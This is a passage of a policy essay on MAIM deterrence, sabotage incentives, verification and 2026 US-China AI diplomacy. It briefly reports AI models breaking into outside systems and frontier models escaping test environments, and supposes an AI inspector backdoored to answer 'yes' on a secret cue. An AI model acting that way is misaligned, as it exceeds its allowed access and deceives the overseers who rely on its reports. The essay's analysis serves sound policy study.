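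The political scientist Michael Mazarr considers this difference fatal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (mutual assured destruction). Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the official response to a rival's progress.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple equation to show what retaliation does. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming its enemy and winning a prize worth V. If it fails, it suffers damage D, and the strike costs it I either way. It breaks even when

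V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize would have to be worth 1,020 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. Forces that survive a first strike make the chance of success, π, very small, so hardly any prize is large enough and both sides can safely wait.

Waiting isn't safe in the paper's model of an AGI race, because the winner either controls its AI and dominates the loser, or fails to control it and ruins both. The loser can't retaliate afterwards. MAIM is meant to address this by having the state that might lose threaten sabotage earlier, while it can still carry it out.

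Schelling observed that a threat deters only if it comes with a promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. A government that threatens sabotage is therefore practising deterrence if it names an activity, attacks only that activity and tolerates the rest. If it attacks whatever alarms it, it is waging preventive war, even if it calls this deterrence.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in their RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. This is persuasive if the bid is real. But the country that decides whether it is real also gains from delaying its rival, and would be tempted to see an ordinary commercial lead as a bid for dominance.

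### What a target saves by stopping

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would change a determined government's mind. The government would lose its program by stopping, just as it would if a rival attacked, so it might as well continue and hope that no attack comes.

A hypothetical example illustrates when this objection holds. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and needs to spend another 10 to get there. If rivals have a probability q of stopping it, racing is worth 100 × (1 − q) − 10 on average. The government compares that with the value of holding back.

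| Value of holding back | Extra punishment if rivals stop the project | Government holds back if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.9 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 30 | None | 0.6 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.4 |

The RAND objection describes the first row, in which holding back leaves the government with nothing. Only near-certain sabotage deters it.

Hendrycks and Khoja have something like the third row in mind. They would threaten sabotage in response to especially dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion (fully automated AI research). A country that avoided recursion could keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would have something to protect.

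They also argue that the threat is useful even against a country that races anyway. That country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was.

The second row shows the dangerous way to strengthen the threat. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects that the threat of delay alone would not outweigh the prospect of world dominance, so states would have to threaten targets outside AI as well. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the project likely to fail. Threats of punishment tend to be less stable, and here they could lead to general war.

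The objection therefore defeats a broad threat against advanced AI but not a narrow one against recursion, as long as the target believes the rest of its program is safe. Mazarr points out, however, that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack. So even a narrow threat gives the target a reason to hurry and the attacker a reason not to wait for better evidence.

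### Where to draw the line

A narrow threat needs a line that the target can recognise and avoid. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern this line:

- the target cannot get what it wants without crossing the line
- the other side can tell when the target crosses it
- the other side can explain clearly where it is
- the other side has the means to carry out its threat
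- it has the will to do so
- the threatened cost outweighs what the target would gain
- the target weighs costs and benefits at all

The usual example of a line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this comes too late, because systems that write ordinary software one week could be improving themselves the next, and they might reach a decisive advantage before a foreign government could notice, confirm the report and decide what to do. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence at months to years. If a government needs three months to respond, the line works if that process takes a year but not if it takes six weeks. Nobody has good evidence about which is closer to the truth.

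Gradual progress is harder to deter. Each new model does a little more of its developer's research than the last, so a country can approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already be visible, because AI agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. If so, the United States has already moved some way toward full automation, and nobody has specified what level of automation is off limits.

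A government also can't easily forbid the abilities that lead to recursion while allowing others, because a model trained to be excellent at programming will probably be good at AI research too. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and that a finished model can improve a good deal when engineers give it better tools.

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such red lines can work. One former researcher at a frontier company described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters thought a threshold would be hard to specify. A benchmark score is precise, but a harmless model could reach it and a dangerous one could fall short.

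Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that none would be shot down.

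These cases show that a vague line can work, but they involve events that everyone can recognise and date, such as a blackout or a drone over Poland. Vagueness about the response is tolerable when the act is that clear. Under MAIM the act would be vague too, because no such event marks the point at which an AI company has automated a further tenth of its research, and its own managers may disagree about whether it has happened.

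Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Foreign governments can see chip factories and large data centers far more easily than they can see what software is doing. But many harmless uses of AI would also cross that line, and it would need to move as training became more efficient. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computing than outsiders had assumed, so a dangerous project could fall below a limit that had looked strict a year earlier.

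The reply weakens Abecassis's objection about red lines but does not refute it. Governments could deter a sudden, obvious move to full automation, but they would have trouble deterring the gradual one that companies are making.

### What each side can see

Even a well-chosen line deters only if each government can tell whether the other has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they can in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

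Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest signs of AI progress to watch, but they can be misleading. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials in Washington in January 2025 partly because the company had improved its algorithms, which satellites can't detect. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Development is spread across many companies and sites, including at least a dozen in the United States alone. The spying needed to follow it all could also help the spy's own country catch up, so the target will do its best to stop it.

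False alarms and missed threats are both dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. In the other, American spies miss a new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

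False alarms also weaken deterrence before anyone attacks, because a government gains less from restraint if rivals might sabotage its program anyway. For the government in the table whose restrained program is worth 30, racing is worth 20 if rivals have a 70% chance of stopping it, so it holds back. But if the chance that rivals sabotage the restrained program by mistake is above one in three, restraint is worth less than 20 and racing becomes the better choice.

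A rival's first nuclear test was easier to detect than its first superintelligence will be. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test on paper filters in 1949. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. The first superintelligence will release nothing for an aircraft to collect. Its owner may not recognise it at once either, since even a side's assessments of its own AI are imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues note.

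Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections. Intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare to sabotage them whether or not anyone writes a doctrine.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it is a weaker defence of the doctrine itself. If two governments misread each other, they may only spend more on AI if they have no plan for sabotage, whereas they will be under pressure to attack if they have promised to do so at a certain point.

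Abecassis points out that the reasoning behind the hope for inspections is also circular. A government is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross the line, but it can't make that threat convincingly until it can tell when a project has crossed, and it needs inspections to tell.

Espionage could break the circle as long as security stays weak enough to allow it. A spy who copies a model's weights can run the model and measure what it can do, but the copy does not show what the model's owner is training next.

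### Whether sabotage would work and who would dare

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja object that the list describes deterrence by retaliation, which MAIM does not depend on. Their objection applies to some of the features but not all.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | The same feature in AI | Whether MAIM needs it |
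|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable trigger | Progress is gradual | Yes, at least roughly |
| Attacks that everyone can see coming | States may be able to hide projects | Yes |
| A known attacker | Attackers can disguise themselves | Only for sending a warning |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | Mostly not, since a wrecked data center leaves its owner's hackers at work |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail | Partly, since a likely failure can deter |
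| Weapons that stay under control | AI may not | No, this danger is one reason for the threat |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet | Yes |

The third row is a bigger problem than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. They say the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who did it, but they also want attackers to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it is approaching the line. A developer that blames a spoiled training run on faulty chips won't know it has been warned. To make the warning clear, the attacker has to reveal itself and give up the anonymity that made the mild attack safe.

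Ruining one training run is fairly easy, but stopping a country from trying again is much harder. Abecassis reports that teams in simulated crises commonly sabotage each other's projects, and that both sides then continue at a slower pace. He had yet to see a game in which hacking or even missiles stopped AI development altogether. These games are a small sample of invented crises, but their results fit the record of past attacks on nuclear programs, which mostly delayed them.

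Delay might be enough, since Hendrycks and Khoja want to postpone destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can set up something more reliable. But if each attack gains only six months, a saboteur has to succeed twice a year against a target that improves its defences every time. States would then resort to the higher rungs of the escalation ladder sooner than MAIM's supporters hope.

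The United States and China have poor means of attacking each other's AI projects with conventional weapons. Mazarr argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Disabling one frontier project would take far fewer strikes, but Delaney notes that China seems to have no way of showing Washington that its long-range missiles carry conventional warheads. An American president would have minutes to decide whether missiles flying towards data centers in Texas were nuclear.

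Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that China would risk sabotage. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that nuclear retaliation was a greater risk than American domination, which may never come. Washington could make them more hesitant by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centers. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, called this "effective hardening" and conceded that it was plausible, though destabilizing.

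Bombing a data center in peacetime would also be an abnormal response to training an AI model, which is a normal business activity today. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that a state might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid losing its sovereignty.

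Both countries would probably be willing to carry out the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, since they already hack each other and covert sabotage would be a short step further. Their willingness to launch missile strikes is much more doubtful, which matters because these lower rungs may not be enough to stop a rival. MAIM therefore looks fairly credible as a threat to slow a rival down, but much less credible as a threat to stop one.

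### What Delaney's 25% means

Delaney later tried to put a number on the argument. He reduced it to three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

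Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

Multiplying the credences is correct even if the premises are closely linked, because Delaney defined the second credence as conditional on the first premise and the third as conditional on the first two. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on his description of the premises as "largely independent".

Independence would matter if he had judged each premise on its own, which is easy to do by accident. The true figure could then be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on how the premises were related. They could reinforce one another, since a China frightened enough to attack hard would be more likely to make Washington give way. They could also conflict, since the American government that frightened China most would be one determined to win at any cost, and therefore the least likely to back down.

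A reader who answered Delaney expected a strong positive link and put the premises at 90%, 95% and 70% for low-level sabotage, which multiply to about 60%. For direct strikes, the same reader lowered the second premise to 20%, which reduced the result to about 13%. Another reader thought 70% was much too high for the first premise, because elderly party leaders, hearing confident reports from their own technology companies, would not believe that American AI could end their rule. The estimates depend heavily on what counts as sabotage and on guesses about a few people in Beijing.

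The 25% figure also does not include the worst outcome. Delaney's numbers imply a 42% chance that China fears American superintelligence and delays it by force (0.7 × 0.6). That 42% consists of a 25% chance that the United States backs down and a 17% chance that it does not, which leaves the two countries in a violent confrontation that neither has agreed to end. Policymakers should care about the 17% at least as much as the 25%.

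The calculation leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters want most, in which the threat alone persuades Washington not to race. In that case, China would never need to attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney acknowledges that Washington might decide not to race if it expected to give way, but his three numbers do not count that case because they are estimates of how often sabotage would succeed.

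### What Washington and Beijing have said

A threat can deter only if the other side hears it from someone who could carry it out. Rendall and colleagues quote a September 2026 message in which President Trump claimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States will stay ahead. If Chinese officials took the first part literally, it would support the premise MAIM depends on, that the loser of the race loses everything. But Trump did not indicate in that message what Washington would do if China were winning.

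Chinese officials have been more specific about the dangers. Gunitsky (2026) notes in *We're all going to die?* that in September the state security minister warned of American AI's risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping their test environments. These are mild versions of the two fears in the MAIM argument, a rival's use of AI and AI that nobody controls. As Gunitsky describes them, neither warning included a threat of sabotage.

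Mazarr sees no sign that either government expects a sudden strategic defeat, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. This calm would explain what puzzled Abecassis in 2025: why had the world seen little beyond export controls if rivals have such strong reasons to sabotage each other's AI?

Mazarr expects the calm to last because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment will give one country absolute power. In that case, there would be no clear occasion for an attack under MAIM and little need for one. But if he is wrong, two governments that have never discussed a red line may have to work out where it is during a crisis. Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed making AI projects harder to disable, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM calls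 for. Mazarr did this in his own essay, and Karl Mueller in a paper with a colleague, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

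## Measures that could reduce the incentive to strike first

Making AI projects harder to disable is one of several ways to make an attack less tempting. In the simple model of theft and attack, a laggard's choice depends on four factors, all of which governments can influence: the chance that theft restores parity, the chance that an attack works, how much the laggard would lose by attacking, and how much it fears a decisive lead.

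The laggard is most tempted to attack when the leader has secured its weights but not its data centers. The table starts from that case and shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, before an attack stopped being worthwhile.

| What changes | From | To | Measures that might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that theft restores parity | 0.1 | 0.3 | Slower or weaker security upgrades |
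| Chance that an attack works | 0.7 | 0.5 | Spare sites, hardened buildings |
| Cost of attacking | 20 | 30 | Threats of retaliation |
| Chance that the lead becomes decisive | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defences against AI-enabled weapons, inspections |
| Loss if it does | 100 | 67 | Promises of restraint, shared benefits |

The numbers are hypothetical, and few real measures would change any of them that much, but smaller changes add up. If the chance that an attack works fell to 0.6 and the chance of a decisive lead fell to 0.4, the laggard would gain nothing by attacking.

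### Improving security without setting a deadline

A laggard that expects much tighter security around the leader's model weights may attack before it is in place. Tightening security slowly does not by itself help against a laggard that looks ahead, because the weights end up equally secure whether the work takes six months or three years. The extra time helps only if something else changes in the meantime. For example, the laggard's own models and chip factories might improve, or the two governments might find some other reason to trust each other.

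The model also implies that the leader should protect its data centers before its weights. With the model's numbers, the laggard has no reason to attack at a given stage if an attack's chance of success is at most 0.4 higher than theft's. Suppose the chances start at 0.7 for an attack and 0.5 for theft. If the leader first spreads out its data centers, cutting the attack's chance to 0.5, and then secures its weights, cutting theft's chance to 0.1, the difference never exceeds 0.4. If it secured the weights first, the difference would reach 0.6.

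A laggard that expected the second step might still attack before the first, so the leader would need to offer some reassurance before announcing the plan.

Sudden secrecy can itself alarm a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. An AI company that abruptly tightened security for one model would give a similar hint. If it tightened security for every model on a fixed timetable, outsiders would learn much less about what it had just built.

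Improving security slowly, though, leaves models exposed to theft for longer. If thieves have a 2% chance of success each month, a company that takes three years to finish the improvements has about a 52% chance of losing a model in that time. Companies can limit this risk by immediately finishing the measures that stop criminals and disgruntled employees but do less to keep out a major intelligence service.

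### Surviving an attack

In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb the first strike and still be able to respond. In the early 1950s, a surprise attack could have destroyed many American bombers on their bases, so a president who feared one had reason to launch them first. Submarines and hardened missile silos later removed much of that pressure, because enough weapons would survive an attack for a president to wait and find out whether an alarm was real.

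Frelinger and Mueller draw on this history in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-improving, AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster however the race goes, and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible. They do not aim to win the race or slow it.

Resilience makes an attack less likely to work. Suppose a strike on a data center has a 70% chance of destroying it. If the leader spreads its AI chips evenly over ten data centers instead of keeping them all in one, and the attacker has to destroy at least eight to hold back the leader's project, the attack's chance of success falls from 70% to about 38%. In the model, that is low enough to make attack pointless even if theft is impossible. The attacker would also have to start a much bigger war. But the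 calculation assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently, and a flaw in software that all ten sites use could disable them together.

Iran's strikes on Amazon support the general idea, since customers with a copy of their data in another region could resume work.

The other half of the strategy, countering AI-enabled weapons, reduces the fear that a lead in AI will be decisive. It has the unusual advantage of reassuring the government that adopts it. If American networks and forces could withstand a Chinese breakthrough, a president would have less reason to order the strikes on Chinese data centers that Stokes wants the Pentagon to prepare. China could protect itself in the same way, and neither government would have to trust the other or even talk to it.

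MAIM's supporters would object that vulnerability to sabotage keeps both countries from racing, and that a government whose projects can survive sabotage has one less reason for restraint. A Chinese planner might well see ten fortified American sites as preparation for a bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also would not limit the pace of development, so it offers little protection against an AI that its own developers cannot control. Spreading development across ten sites gives a thief more places to break in, and the SL5 task force does not yet know whether developers can securely train one model across several sites.

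### Agreeing to limit defences

Governments could instead agree to leave their largest data centers exposed to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest by analogy with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty let each side defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area. Each country monitored the other mainly by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide what they were building. This worked fairly well. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

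Countries could also use satellites to check compliance with a limit on physical hardening, because nobody can dig a huge data center into a mountain without roads, spoil heaps and years of work. A limit on digital security would be almost impossible to check, because a company that proved to foreign inspectors how weak its network was would also show them how to break into it.

The analogy is also weaker than it looks. The treaty left cities open to retaliation but let both countries protect their missiles in hardened silos and submarines. This combination made a first strike pointless. A ban on hardened data centers would do the opposite by preserving each side's ability to strike first. In the model, such a ban makes sense only if the threat of sabotage persuades both sides not to race. If the weights were secure, that threat would have to lower the chance of a decisive lead to about one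 in three.

An AI agreement would also need a different exit clause from that of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let either party withdraw on six months' notice. That was acceptable when building a national missile defence took a decade, but a country's entire lead in AI can be six months.

### Putting data centers far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centers in remote areas, as governments did with many missile silos, so that a strike would not kill people in a nearby city. But this would also make a strike more likely, because the prospect of killing civilians would do less to deter an attacker.

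Remote siting could make a first strike more likely, because a president who would never bomb a suburb might consider bombing an isolated building in a desert. In the model, neither side attacks if theft has between a 0.30 and a 0.56 chance of restoring parity. If remote siting in both countries reduced the penalty for attacking from 20 to 15, that range would shrink to between 0.40 and 0.42.

MAIM's supporters would probably accept this, since they want the threat of an attack to be believable. A government that wants to prevent attacks altogether could still choose remote sites, but it would have to deter a rival in some other way, for instance by warning that it would treat the destruction of a desert data center like an attack on a city. The rival might not believe the warning. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers threats of punishment especially hard to make credible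 against limited or deniable attacks, which a rival would probably try first.

Siting is also limited because only some of the targets can be moved. Companies can train models almost anywhere with enough electricity, but they want many of the chips that handle customers' requests to be near those customers.

### Promising not to attack

As an alternative to MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States make this commitment official doctrine. The United States would also use new AI abilities with restraint, so that other countries do not think it means to subjugate them. The two governments would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

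Mazarr calls the plan Resilient Equilibrium, and its other measures are meant to make the promise safer to keep. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also protect its AI infrastructure, power grids and networks well enough that they keep working through an attack and the country can retaliate afterwards. He considers this resilience the most important part.

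He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A government can easily make a pledge, and could quickly break it if it feared defeat. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners have generally not relied on that promise.

India and Pakistan offer a more encouraging precedent. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities, even after years in which they fought. Neither has openly attacked a listed site. This is modest evidence that a similar agreement would work for AI, because both countries also have nuclear weapons to deter such an attack, and neither expected the other's reactors to end their rivalry for good. The lists are still useful, because a government that bombed a listed site could not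 plausibly claim to have misunderstood the agreement.

Parts of Mazarr's plan conflict. He wants the United States to reassure China through transparency, but also to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. He wants American agencies to learn as much as they can about Chinese projects, which would probably mean breaking into networks whose owners cannot tell whether an intruder is there to spy or to sabotage. Agreed inspections might provide some of the same information with less alarm.

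### What inspectors could find out

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" and explain why inspections are harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear programs need distinctive plants that inspectors can examine without looking into the rest of the economy. But civilian and military AI are closely intertwined and often work in the same way, so a thorough inspector would have to look into a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones.

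How much of a problem this is depends on what the inspector is trying to confirm.

| What the inspector examines | What it could show | How it could help a thief or attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and number of chips | The most computing a project could be doing | Only slightly, since satellites already show much of this |
| Records kept by the chips | Whether a large training run took place | Which machines are likely to hold the weights |
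| Tests of a finished model | What the model can do | Whether it is worth stealing |
| Code, research plans and staff | How far AI has taken over AI research | Research secrets, and people to recruit |

MAIM's supporters most want to detect intelligence recursion, and the best evidence of it is in the last row, where an inspection exposes the most information. Counting chips exposes very little, but it cannot show whether people or machines are directing the research.

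One compromise is to have inspectors check records kept by AI chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights that can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer also keeps a log of the training run. An inspector picks some fingerprints, asks the developer where in the log they belong, and has a small part of the training repeated to check that the log is genuine.

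The inspector would need to examine only a few hundred chips. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, and a sample of 500 more than 99% of the time. But the inspector could not sample chips they did not know about, such as smuggled ones. The parties to an agreement would therefore need a reliable count of the chips before they could trust the chips' records.

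AI might help inspect material that no government wants foreigners to read. The two countries could agree on an AI inspector and run it on a sealed computer inside the developer's building. The inspector would read the code and logs, and the computer would output only a "yes" or "no" on whether the project complied. In the late 1990s, nuclear experts built prototypes of a similar system that could confirm a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design.

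Both countries would have to trust the AI inspector, though, and either could have tampered with the inspector's training data to make it answer "yes" on a secret cue. They could reduce that risk if each supplied an inspector and both inspectors had to agree, but then either country could block a favourable result by rigging its own inspector.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower check that would avoid much of this difficulty. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since they could charge governments more, keep their access to lucrative markets and use state resources to meet the standards.

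This could ease the fear of a surprise attack, because each side could better see which AI systems the other had connected to its weapons. It would do much less to ease the fear of a breakthrough, because a civilian company could automate its own research without building anything the cartel would class as military.

Experts also disagree about whether more openness would come with more speed or less. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage answers that racing makes companies neglect safety and security, and says this is already happening. Kreps is right to worry about uncertainty, but her remedy needs both speed and transparency, and competitors under pressure are more likely to speed up than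 to become more transparent.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

A laggard that expected to live reasonably well under the leader's dominance would have less reason to attack. The leader could promise not to use its AI for conquest and share profits, new medicines or access to its models. Barnett and Scher list mechanisms for credible non-aggression and benefit sharing among the topics that still need research.

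A promise of restraint faces the commitment problem, because the leader will be much stronger when the time comes to keep it. Shared benefits can start immediately, so the laggard can see them, but the leader can usually take them away. For example, an American company can cut off access to a model on American servers. Weights and chips on Chinese soil would be much harder to take back, but handing them over would shrink the American lead, so the leader is least willing to share the benefits that a rival could rely on.

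President Reagan struggled to convince the Soviet Union that he would share his planned missile shield. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the Americans would not even share milking machines. An American promise to share superintelligence would meet similar doubt today. In November, the US government tightened its chip restrictions only days before President Trump met Xi Jinping.

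Exchanging benefits in small instalments would help reduce the incentive to strike first. The leader might supply a limited number of chips every few months in return for inspections, and either side could stop if the other cheated. But once its lead became decisive, the leader would want little from the laggard and so have little reason to send the next instalment. The laggard would know this from the start.

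Shared danger may be a better basis for cooperation than generosity. In the most elaborate version of the game model RAND published in June 2026, the growing risks of misuse, uncontrolled AI and proliferation can make cooperation possible between rivals who would otherwise sabotage each other. Winning the race is worth less if the winner also suffers from those risks.

### What the United States and China have agreed

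On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two governments proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent said that Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

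Trump and Xi's Washington summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two governments did agree to set up the incident channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

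Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

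By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

These details matter because the two countries have a poor record of answering each other in a crisis. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

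A working channel would be most useful for accidents. AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all broken into outside systems during tests that went wrong. If an American model did the same to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered the intrusion. A prompt warning could prevent that mistake. But a deliberate attacker would also call the intrusion an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence, such as logs from the test. Those logs might reveal something about the model.

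The channel could therefore reduce the danger of a false alarm, but it would not make theft harder, protect a data center or make a decisive lead less likely. Sharing test methods could achieve more over time. If both countries measured a model's abilities the same way, each could more easily believe the other's results, and inspectors could build on the shared methods. The agreement to involve humans in major military operations is much harder to check, since no satellite can show whether a person or a program gave an order.

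### What the White House accord covers

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team should test that monitoring, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and a board committee should oversee the results.

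The accord is voluntary. It mentions possible later laws but does not require any. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On December 3 the administration and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards should follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

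Under the accord's security measures, as Mascellino describes them, companies should watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks from their models and keep the models from hacking outside systems by accident. His account mentions no commitment to protect weights from theft or data centers from attack. The accord therefore does little to raise or lower a rival's incentive to strike first. Companies near SL3 can stay there, and Beijing has no date by which stealing their models will become impossible.

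If the January standards covered the protection of weights, the auditors would give Washington a regular, independent view of how exposed each company's weights were to theft. They could also try out methods that international inspectors might one day use. But under the accord the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so China will see their findings only if the company or the American government shares them.
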